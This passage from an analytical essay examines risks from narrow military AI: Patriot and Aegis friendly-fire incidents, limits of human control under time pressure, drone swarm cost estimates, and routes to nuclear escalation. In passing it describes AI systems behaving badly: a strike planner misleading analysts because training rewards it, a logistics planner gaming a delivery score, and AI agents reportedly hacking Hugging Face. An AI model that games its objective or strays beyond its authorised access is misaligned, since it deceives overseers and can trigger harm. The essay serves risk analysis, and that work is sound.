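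The armed forces were investigating themselves and had an interest in defending an expensive system, but their finding about Aegis rests on second-by-second recordings that contradicted the crew's memories. If the finding is right, Aegis stayed under human control, because it fired only when the captain turned the key. The case is better evidence that a human decision can be a poor safeguard when the person has only a minute to make it and relies on colleagues who are wrong.

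### The Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system used against missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied planes after the system itself made the first mistake. The first plane, shot down on 22 March, was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply to its electronic query. Its criteria covered many types of missile from around the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Tornado should have sent a friendly reply, but its transponder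 had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the target as its path changed.

The British inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, using the word to describe the crew's limited contact with headquarters rather than any use of AI. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly plane.

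This case closely resembles the faulty interceptor described earlier. The Patriot applied its criteria correctly, but the people responsible had not foreseen that a returning Tornado jet would meet them. The crew could have held their fire, but what they had learned discouraged it.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the plane was misidentified as an Iraqi missile at both batteries, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain either error, so it is hard to divide the blame between the machine and the crews. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*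 (2004) reports that the American investigation of the Tornado case found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and hit at least eight. They also shot down two allied aircraft, during a 30-day period in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. That is a low error rate, roughly one in 20,000 flights, but almost a fifth of the 11 targets were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is on the same side, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots.

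The board said the Patriot operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly planes. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

More oversight helps only if operators can exercise it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several accidents in detail, including the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases. They argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision. In their view, real control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the system's output.

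The crew that fired on the Tornado fell short on all three counts. Their training had not focused on false alarms, their communications were poor, and they had learned to trust the software. Bode and Watts chose accidents to study closely, so their work cannot show how often human control fails, but it does explain how a person can make the decision to fire and still add little protection.

### How many seconds a person has

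Future crews may have less than a minute to respond. Suppose a missile flies at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in about 29 seconds. If thirty such missiles arrive together and one officer reviews them in turn, the officer has about one second for each.

The officer actually has less time than that, because the ship also needs time to shoot. If destroying a missile takes ten seconds from the order to fire, the officer must finish within about 19 seconds, or less than two-thirds of a second per missile.

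Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. At five seconds per missile, one officer could review only five of the thirty missiles before they struck. Six officers working in parallel could review them all. One officer could also do so if the radar detected the missiles 102 kilometres away, but a missile that flies close to the sea stays below the horizon until it is much nearer.

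The wording of such a rule also matters. A system could comply with a five-second delay by displaying all thirty recommendations at once, waiting five seconds and firing at every target. The officer would then have only a sixth of a second per target.

In practice, he would probably make one decision for the whole group. This can be a reasonable use of human judgement, since he may be able to tell that his ship is under attack even if he can't examine every track. But a group decision would not save an airliner that the computer had wrongly included among the thirty.

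People can also lose control when software only gives advice. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque decision-support systems can leave people with little influence over decisions they formally make.

Some of this pressure is avoidable. The Patriot crews in Iraq used procedures meant for a massed attack, such as thirty missiles in half a minute, but they faced nine ballistic missiles in a month. An armed force could use slower procedures until a massed attack began, if it could recognise when to switch.

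### Predictable to the user, unpredictable to the enemy

People could make up for the lack of time by deciding beforehand what a weapon will do, but only if they can predict its behavior. Commanders want to know which targets a weapon will attack and under what conditions, but in a fight between autonomous weapons the enemy can exploit the same knowledge. Aguirre argues that making a weapon predictable to its user therefore conflicts with making it unpredictable to its adversary. Simple, fixed rules make a weapon easier for its user to predict, while flexibility and improvisation make it harder for the adversary to predict.

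For example, an interceptor might fire only at objects that approach faster than 200 metres a second. Its crew can easily understand this rule and know that the interceptor won't fire at a helicopter. An enemy who discovers the rule will send slow drones. The makers could lower the limit, but the enemy would look for another gap. Eventually the makers might let the software adjust its own rule in response to new attacks. The interceptor would then be harder to fool, but its crew could no longer be sure that it wouldn't fire at a helicopter.

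The conflict is only partial, because a weapon can vary its behaviour at random within fixed boundaries. A drone that chooses its route at random but never leaves a certain valley is hard to ambush, and its commander still knows where it won't go. The commander needs to foresee the worst the drone might do, but doesn't need to predict every turn it takes.

An enemy can also exploit boundaries. If the drone never leaves the valley, enemy vehicles can wait just outside, and if it never fires near a hospital, they can park beside one. Commanders may have excellent reasons to keep such rules, but the rules put them at a military disadvantage that grows as the enemy learns.

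The conflict is strongest for weapons that fight other machines. It is weaker for a drone that attacks trucks, because the drivers have fewer ways to probe the drone's rules. The section on nuclear war examines chain reactions between machines that fight each other.

### Jamming and weapons that nobody can recall

A commander can recall a weapon only if he can communicate with it. A remote-controlled drone sends pictures to its pilot and receives commands over a radio link, which an enemy can jam with radio noise. Designers therefore have to choose what the drone does when it loses contact. If it lands or flies home, an enemy can defeat it just by jamming the link. If it continues by itself, jamming no longer stops it, but its commander can't stop it either, because his order to abort would have to travel over the same link.

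The war in Ukraine has put designers under this pressure. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief named loitering munitions, and countermeasures against them such as jamming, as critical to the country's defence. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. He singled out Russia's Lancet, which tracks targets with an onboard computer, as particularly difficult to defend against. Such munitions typically need no human control after launch.

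Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, describes the Lancet as circling an area chosen in advance and then attacking a preselected target without human intervention. He says Ukraine's Punisher drones can also attack without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their drones can do and whether anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in combat, so these accounts need some caution.

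How much the machine decides after contact ends also matters. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but the gunners have already chosen where it will land. A drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has picked and flies the last few seconds alone is similar. A drone that searches for an hour and chooses a target from whatever it finds leaves far more time for the situation to change, for example if a ceasefire begins or refugees enter the area.

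American policy reflects this difference. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy classes munitions that home in on prespecified types of target as semi-autonomous, and reserves "autonomous" for weapons that can choose their own targets. Jamming pushes designers towards autonomous weapons, but does not force them to let weapons choose their own targets.

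### Limits of time, area and target

Armed forces have better reasons than almost any other user of AI to insist on control. An unpredictable weapon can kill their own soldiers, and no commander can plan operations around it. Their published principles reflect this. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the Pentagon adopted a principle of "governability" in 2020, which requires developers to look for unintended consequences in advance and build in ways to deactivate a system. Britain and NATO have adopted similar principles. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed a political declaration that commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

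Designers can also build in limits that work without a radio link. The Israeli Harpy, an older loitering munition that attacks radars, searches within a particular area and can return to base if it finds none. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, proposes judging human control over a weapon by time, geography and discernment.

Limits on a weapon's payload, flight time and area of operation are valuable because they cap the damage even when every other form of control has failed. If a drone carries one warhead, can fly for half an hour and stays within a square ten kilometres on each side, its makers know that it will hit at most one target in that square, even if they don't know which.

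Time is the most dependable limit, since a drone's fuel runs out whatever its software does. Area is less dependable because it relies on navigation, and false satellite signals could mislead a drone about its position. The target is the least dependable limit because the weapon has to recognise it. In Iraq, the Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it destroyed two planes because it misidentified them as missiles.

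Limits that work in one place may also fail in another. Defense One (2025) notes that a warship firing at a boat that is racing towards it in open water is unlikely to hurt bystanders. But armed forces are now adding autonomy to defences on land, where there are many more. The US Marine Corps has begun training with a vehicle-mounted system that tracks drones much faster than a human can and attacks them with jamming, missiles or a cannon. In March 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make the system more autonomous.

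In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new, but that modern AI is being used in many more kinds of operation than earlier, more bounded systems were. The group considers this wider use the most urgent problem.

Competition also weakens the motive the objection relies on. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* observes that human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage against an opponent whose machines act without waiting for it. Commanders who value control may still give some of it up if they think they will otherwise lose. They can't count on their opponents to show restraint, because no binding global agreement on military AI holds both sides to the same limits.

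Written principles may also fail in practice, as they did when the Patriot battery lacked radio equipment. Eurasia Review proposes that contractors demonstrate, under stress, how long it takes to withdraw a system's authority everywhere it is active, and that independent records confirm the result. This would be much better evidence than a written promise that the system can be switched off.

The objection is still largely right about single weapons. The harm from two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights did not spread beyond the crews and their families, and the Defense Science Board responded by recommending more human control. Limits on how long a weapon can operate, where, and against which targets make it very unlikely that one runaway drone or interceptor could itself kill millions. But those limits do not restrict how a government responds after such a weapon hits one of its planes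 or ships.

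## The objection that narrow systems are too limited

Even if a narrow military system has the wrong goal and its operators lose control of it, it may be too limited to destroy humanity. A machine built to intercept missiles or choose bombing targets lacks most of the abilities it would need.

### Five limits

A narrow system cannot act outside its task. If a missile interceptor began to treat every aircraft as a missile, people could escape it by staying on the ground. It could not attack them at home or harm their crops, hospitals or governments.

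A narrow system also cannot model its overseers well enough to outwit them. A strike planner may mislead its analysts by accident if training rewards it for choosing targets where evidence is scarce. But it has no model of the analysts, so it cannot find a new way to mislead them once they notice the pattern.

A narrow weapon system cannot resupply itself. A shipboard interceptor system, for example, fires until its magazine is empty, and then sailors have to reload it. They depend on ammunition factories, ports and power stations, all of which need workers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that robots would not be building and launching other robots by themselves any time soon. Until robots can do that, a weapon that killed people everywhere would also kill the workers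 needed to keep it running.

People would fight back, and a narrow system cannot adapt to organised resistance. They could learn what it looks for and hide those things, attack its bases or cut off its power. A trained system usually keeps behaving as it learned to until engineers retrain it, and the engineers would be among the people resisting it.

A narrow system also cannot reach everyone. Even a weapon that killed 99.9 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million alive, probably including some submarine crews and people on remote islands. Humanity would not be extinct, though the catastrophe could still be existential if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation.

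A more general argument, which does not depend on any of these limits, is that giving weapons to a narrow system never determines whether humanity survives. If a weapon attacks people its operators want to spare, the operators will try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, humanity survives and can learn from the disaster. If they never succeed, the system must be capable enough to have obtained weapons for itself, so arming it did not change the outcome.

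The argument does not account for the chance that the system stops, or is stopped, too late. If a weapon wrecked civilisation before its fuel ran out, the survivors might not recover. The argument also assumes that only a clever system can be unstoppable, but people can fail to stop something very simple if there is enough of it. Whether a narrow system could do that much damage before it stopped therefore depends on scale.

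### The cost of a drone swarm

Swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with each other, are the hardest case for the objection because their numbers might make up for what each drone lacks. In the discussion of Bogosian's essay, one participant pointed out that a bullet can already kill someone for 25 cents. Another answered that the main cost of shooting someone is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce.

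In his essay for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre estimated that a small anti-personnel drone could cost as little as $100. He assumed half the drones would fail, which raises the cost per death to $200, and doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He judged that such drones would be as cost-effective to make and use as a nuclear weapon, and much cheaper to develop.

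In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin estimated the cost of killing everyone with drones. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed a price of $30 per drone, based on a small camera drone on sale in 2018. If every drone killed one person, the drones would cost $300 billion, excluding the cost of delivering them and overcoming defences. He thought this was more than terrorists or even superpowers could afford.

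| | Aguirre | Turchin |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a drone | $100 | $30 |
| Drones that kill someone | half | all |
| Allowance for delivery | doubles the cost | none |
| Cost per death | $400 | $30 |
| Number of deaths | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Total cost | $40 million | $300 billion |

At Aguirre's rate, killing eight billion people would take 16 billion drones and cost $3.2 trillion. If Turchin had made Aguirre's allowances for failure and delivery, the cost using his $30 drones would be $120 per death, or just under $1 trillion in total.

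Drones in use today cost more than either of them assumed. Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, puts the price of explosive-carrying drones in current wars at $500 and says that 75 per cent of some types never reach a target. If both figures applied to the same type of drone, the cost for each one that reached a target would be $2,000. Reaching eight billion targets would then cost $16 trillion, about a sixth of the world's annual economic output.

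Turchin estimated that mass production could bring the price of a drone down to about $1.30. He used a cost model in which the price falls by about 18 per cent every time production doubles, so making 1,000 times as many drones cuts the price of each to a seventh.

Even so, all these totals assume that the last person is as easy to find and kill as the first. Killing each person would take more resources as survivors hid, scattered and defended themselves, so the estimates are least reliable for extinction.

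Aguirre's figures are more useful for assessing smaller catastrophes, and less reassuring about them. Maas and colleagues require at least a million deaths for a global catastrophe. At his rate, killing that many people would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

### Comparing population with production

Ukraine is one of the largest makers of military drones. Dân trí's *Guồng sản xuất UAV Ukraine bứt tốc* (2025), a Vietnamese news report, gives the latest official full-year total, the defence minister's figure of 3 million first-person-view drones in 2025. Pilots steer these drones by watching video from their cameras. At that rate of production, Ukraine would need about 2,700 years to make one drone for every person alive.

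Even at the higher rates Ukrainian officials have given for later years, making eight billion drones would take centuries. In January 2026 a deputy defence minister said that Ukraine intended to make more than 7 million drones that year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). At 7 million a year, eight billion would take more than 1,100 years. Another deputy minister claimed that the country could make 20 million a year if its allies paid for them, according to TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026). That rate would reduce the time to 400 years. The same article gives China's output as about 2 million a year, most of them simple civilian models.

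However, dividing by a fixed output is misleading if output keeps growing. Independent analysts cited by TechRadar estimate that Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025, including naval ones, and could make up to 50% more in 2026. If output grew by 50% every year, the total produced would pass eight billion in about 17 years. It is hard to see who would pay for this. Ukraine also uses up its drones in combat, so they do not accumulate.

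By contrast, the number of drones alone no longer rules out a global catastrophe that kills a million people. Aguirre's assumptions imply that this would take 2 million drones, and Ukraine made more than that in 2025. But those drones had short ranges, mostly needed human pilots, and were used against soldiers and equipment in one war. Nobody could simply turn them on civilians in several regions of the world.

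### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin turned the common objections to his scenario into four conditions under which swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

1. AGI arrives late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become very cheap, at less than $1 each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones themselves.
4. Armed forces around the world adopt swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

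He included the AGI condition because superintelligent AI might otherwise arrive before anyone could build such large swarms. The price condition is far from met, since a $500 drone costs 500 times too much.

Turchin used the nuclear arms race to explain why armed forces might build far more drones than they need. He estimated that the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because it expected to lose most of them to an enemy first strike and missile defences. States that expected to lose most of their drones might overbuild in the same way, and a faulty command could later send the surplus against people whom nobody meant to attack.

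So far, states have had little use for weapons that kill indiscriminately, because armies usually want to kill enemy fighters while sparing their own troops and nearby civilians. In the online discussion of *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, one participant suggested that this is why countries able to mass-produce indiscriminate drones have not done so.

Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone could cause human extinction but were unlikely to, and put the chance at about 1 per cent. He did not derive this number, so it is best treated as a guess. He noted that humanity could survive a swarm that killed nine people out of ten. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

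Maas and colleagues set a lower bar, asking whether autonomous weapons alone could kill a million people, and judged even that unlikely in the near term. They argued that states already have other ways to kill on this scale at similar or lower cost. By the estimates they cite, an American B61 nuclear bomb costs $4.9 million and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million, while Aguirre's swarm would cost $40 million. A swarm might still appeal to a state that could not obtain nuclear material. They quote the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most larger nuclear weapons.

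Their evidence about production is now badly out of date. They relied on a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The forecast may have left out small, cheap drones, but Ukraine alone made 3 million of those in 2025. Maas and colleagues did recognise that states might increase production if they expected a war with an equally powerful state, and that a catastrophe could become feasible if civilian factories switched to making weapons. Their conclusion still seems reasonable, but it now depends less on limits to production than on the difficulty of delivering so many drones and the lack of a reason to do so.

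### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The condition about defences was already in dispute before Turchin wrote. In November 2017 campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny military drones and use them for mass killings. Scharre, who worked at the think tank CNAS, replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was science fiction. He accepted that the technology existed. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he disputed four other assumptions:

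- Governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against them existed.
- Governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure. The United States was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

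Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered him in a January 2018 article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes. They argued that companies were already mass-producing small drones designed to kill people. They estimated that ISIS, which had a budget of about $2 billion in 2015, could have bought millions of these weapons if they had been on the black market. They also doubted that anyone could quickly develop cheap defences for wide areas, and gave the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in the Second World War. Britain had every reason to stop the bombers, but after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective.

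If a defence stops a share *d* of the drones, the attacker must send 1/(1 − *d*) drones for each one that arrives. A defence as weak as Britain's in the Blitz barely changes the number. One that stops 75 per cent makes the attacker send four times as many, and one that stops 95 per cent, twenty times as many, which would raise Turchin's 10 billion drones to 200 billion.

The war in Ukraine provides some support for both sides of this argument. If 75 per cent of some types of small drone never reach a target, whether because of defences or faults, they are much easier to stop than German bombers were. Ukraine has hung nets over miles of roads, similar to the chicken wire Scharre mentions. It also made more than 1,500 defensive drones a day in the winter of 2025–26, according to UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026), but these are for use against the Shahed, a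 larger long-range attack drone. Choussat says that drones cause 80 per cent of the casualties in the war, so they remain deadly despite the countermeasures.

Choussat expects defences to become less effective against drones, especially in cities. Jamming doesn't work on a drone that needs no radio link, and defenders who shoot at small drones often spend more than the drones are worth. He may be right, but the disaster he warns of is the siege of a single city, and he thinks such weapons would attract rogue states partly because the damage would be confined to that city. Campaigners for a ban have also warned of death tolls well short of extinction. In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh described micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands".

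The Blitz is also a poor guide to extinction. Nearly all the bombers got through, yet Britain survived and kept fighting. Weak defences make mass killing easier, but an attacker who wants to kill everyone must also find the people hardest to reach. Turchin noted that small battery-powered drones could fly only one or two kilometres, and said a global risk would require a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. Even then, some people on remote islands and in submarines might survive.

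### Many narrow systems together

The five limits apply to a single narrow system, but a group of narrow systems could avoid some of them. One program could choose targets, another plan routes, a third order ammunition and a fourth break into enemy computers. Together they could do much of an army's work, as one of Bogosian's readers argued.

Turchin goes further, arguing that a large enough robotic army would need hardly any intelligence to attack everyone. Its software would only have to find a person, kill them and repeat. This is a good answer to the claim that only a system that can outwit its overseers could be dangerous, because many people might already be dead by the time the overseers understood what was happening.

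But people would first have to build the army, and connecting its programs would not remove all the limits. A program that orders ammunition still needs people to make it. A group of programs could adapt to resistance if one of them retrained the others, but that program would have to recognise what the resistance was doing. If the group could predict its operators' decisions and plan around them, it would be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense. It would then be dangerous for the reasons alignment researchers already give, and the objection, which is about narrow systems, would not apply. The same would be true if a more capable AI took over the robotic army.

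Joining systems together also makes them harder to predict. Aguirre expects many interacting weapons to behave in ways that nobody could foresee from studying just one. Scharre, despite his doubts about *Slaughterbots*, later told 80,000 Hours that fast military systems might escalate a conflict before people could control it, in a "flash war" like stock market flash crashes. Such a war would not require any machine to reach everyone or make its own ammunition.

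### Danger from incompetence

The incompetence that the objection points to can itself be dangerous, as Aguirre's remark about early versions of AI suggests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings as a risk of AI-powered weapons, along with unexpected escalation and weaker human oversight. For example, a drone that is too limited to deceive its commander may keep attacking after a ceasefire begins because it can't work out that he would want it to stop.

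This is a strong reply to the claim that narrow systems are harmless because they are stupid. It is much weaker as an argument about extinction. A blunder can cause a disaster, but hunting down eight billion people would take sustained competence, and a weapon that performs badly will also waste ammunition, miss people and fail to notice where they are hiding.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a narrow system could destroy humanity by its own force. Even a very large swarm would probably run short of drones or lose track of the last survivors, and the replies give no reason to expect this to change soon. But a narrow system could also set off larger forces that people have already built, such as nuclear arsenals, and the five limits offer little protection against that.

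## How a limited system could start a nuclear war

A machine could help to start a nuclear war without firing anything, because governments have already built thousands of warheads and keep crews on duty to fire them. It would only have to make a few people believe that an attack was under way. For each death, by contrast, a drone swarm would need a drone that somebody had built, armed and delivered.

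Most of the limits on narrow systems matter much less here. An early-warning program cannot leave its task, outwit its overseers, resupply itself or adapt to resistance, but it would not need to. Officers would maintain the missiles, pass on the orders and get round any obstacles, because they would think they were defending their country. Engineers would try to stop a runaway swarm, but they would have no reason to resist a false warning that they believed. The system's reach would still be limited, since even a nuclear war might leave survivors.

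The warning program has almost no power itself, but very powerful people use its output to make decisions. Similarly, a lit match supplies almost none of the energy in a forest fire, and whether it starts one depends on how dry the forest is.

### Five features of an escalation-prone deployment

An AI deployment is escalation-prone if one wrong output can lead states to use more force before anyone corrects it. Five features make this more likely, and American nuclear command and control has all of them. This system consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links that the United States uses to detect nuclear attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows that system through an imaginary first strike.

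- Little time. An intercontinental missile may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning. A hypersonic missile, or one fired from a submarine or from nearby, may give only a few.
- Ambiguous signals. In Hays's scenario, satellites pick up heat that could come from crews preparing missiles for launch, and radars record unusual echoes from the Arctic, although nobody has launched anything.
- Links to other automated systems. Software combines data from many satellites and radars, so one program's mistake can become another program's input.
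- Large forces on alert. American forces have five levels of readiness. According to Hays, they have reached the second-highest only once, during the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- Actions that nobody can undo. Bombers can turn back, but crews cannot disable a land-based missile once they have launched it.

These features are most dangerous together. Ambiguous data matter little if analysts have a week to study them, and a false alarm cannot start a nuclear war within minutes if the warheads are in storage. Removing any one feature gives people another chance to catch a mistake, so a state can make a deployment safer without perfecting its software.

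### Early warning, missile defence, cyber operations and logistics

| Feature | Early warning | Missile defence | Cyber operations | Logistics planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a mistake | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to months | Days |
| Ambiguity | High | High | Very high | Low for its users, higher for rivals |
| Links to other automated systems | Many | Many | Hard to trace | Few |
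| Large forces on alert | Yes | In a crisis | If the network serves nuclear forces | In a crisis |
| Actions that nobody can undo | Only once leaders act on the warning | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Early warning comes closest to having all five features, though officers can still withdraw a warning until leaders act on it.

A missile defence system leaves less time to check a target, and nobody can call back a shot. If the system mistook a rival's reconnaissance plane for a missile and shot it down, it would kill the crew, and the rival would have to work out whether the attack was deliberate. Such mistakes can happen partly because target-recognition software works from a limited library of known signatures. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* suggests that developers could fill the gaps with realistic AI-generated data. This might help the software recognise rare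 targets, but it would also learn any errors in that data.

Aguirre points out in his essay for the Future of Life Institute that a very effective defence against ballistic missiles could upset the present nuclear balance, which rests on each side's ability to destroy the other.

Cyber operations are the most ambiguous of the four, because the victim may not know who broke in or why. Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and Maas and colleagues warn that a state could mistake an attack on the conventional side for one on its nuclear command. A government whose AI agents strayed into a rival's command network might find out late, as OpenAI did after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and might learn of the intrusion from the rival.

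An AI logistics planner is usually harmless, but it could send a misleading signal. During a crisis, a planner that earns points for fast deliveries might send fuel and missile transporters towards a border before anyone asks for them. This would match what the rival's analysts expect to see before an attack, and the planner's score would not account for how they might interpret it. In Hays's scenario, American intelligence officers treat similar Russian movements as a sign of heightened alert. Still, convoys take hours or days to arrive, people would normally approve the orders, and one government could telephone the other, so several other things would have to go wrong before the planner contributed to a war.

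### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues outline six hypothetical routes by which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. They also distinguish several kinds of escalation. Escalation is intentional if a state knowingly uses more force because it expects to gain, inadvertent if leaders act on wrong information, and catalytic if a third party provokes two states into war. It is accidental if human and machine failures combine to cause nuclear use without a properly informed decision.

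The most direct route would be to let AI make nuclear decisions. A system might authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a human had ordered one. Few states seem interested in this, but the Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Officers could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with a few human operators still involved.

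AI could also rush leaders into decisions. Faster weapons leave them less time, and leaders who merely believe that a rival has such weapons may rush too, so a system could contribute to a war before anyone had deployed it. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. In an August 2026 speech, he warned that adversaries could use AI to improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that shorten decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

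Mistakes in civilian or supporting software can matter too. Maas and colleagues mention electrical grids, computers that supply intelligence, and the platforms that carry or guard warheads. If Carlsmith's misaligned grid controller cut power to a town that has an early-warning radar during a crisis, officers would have to decide whether the blackout was a fault or the start of an attack.

False information could mislead leaders more directly. In 2022 a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and in 2023 another fake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted Russian television to announce full mobilisation. Erin Dumbacher, who describes both in *Foreign Affairs*, worries that such a fake could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first. A small group could make one, so this is a plausible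 way for a third party to provoke a war. But leaders have other sources of information, and neither fake changed the course of a war.

Attackers could also use AI to break into nuclear command and control. Victims often need time to identify who attacked them, and a government that expects to lose contact with its nuclear forces has a reason to use them while it still can. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no state that had systematically deployed AI-enabled cyberweapons. They thought AI would clearly strengthen attackers but were less sure it would help defenders as much.

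The broadest route involves threats to a country's ability to retaliate. Nuclear-armed states discourage attacks by keeping some weapons, usually on submarines or mobile launchers, that would survive a first strike. Cheap underwater drones might follow the submarines, and software that searches satellite images might find the launchers. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI could put leaders under pressure to strike first by making retaliation less credible, even if it didn't destroy the ability to retaliate.

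American researchers have the same fear about their own forces. Saalman cites a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab. The paper suggested exploring road-mobile missiles, partly because AI and better sensors threaten submarines. Meanwhile, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is starting to use AI in "left of launch" work, which aims to predict an enemy launch and find forces that the United States could weaken beforehand.

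The danger from drones that track submarines would come from how the other side reacted, even if the drones worked as their owners intended. This is structural risk, and better alignment would do little to reduce it. A planner that sends missile transporters to the border because its score leaves out the rival's reaction is much closer to what alignment researchers study.

Maas and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these routes. They expect the risk to depend partly on luck and partly on how aggressive a country's nuclear posture is, how well AI works with its old equipment, how vulnerable the country believes it is, and whether it keeps talking to its rivals.

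### The comparison with the flash crash

Scharre and one of Bogosian's readers feared that weapons could interact as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. One program's sale lowered the price, which led others to sell, though each may have followed its own rules correctly.

In a simple model, two navies each have an automated patrol system that answers fire with 1.5 times the force it has just received, and each reply takes ten seconds. After ten replies, in less than two minutes, the force is 58 times what it was at the start. If one navy's system answers with only 0.6 times the force, every pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the fight dies down. The fight grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is above one, but each navy knows only its own multiplier, so it cannot tell whether a fight would grow or die down, however thoroughly it tests its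 own system.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how such a fight would end. Stock markets had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause in an important futures market gave prices a chance to steady. The traders also answered to a common authority, and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Nobody has the authority to halt the armed forces of two rival states, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Very low share prices also attract buyers, who help stop a crash, while a state that loses a ship has a reason to shoot back.

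Rival states could agree on substitutes, such as a pause after the first shot or a minimum distance between autonomous vessels. Aguirre doubts that such restraint would last, because a weapon that resists escalation gives its opponent an advantage. In the example above, the navy that answers with 0.6 times the force ends the fight but does less damage than it suffers.

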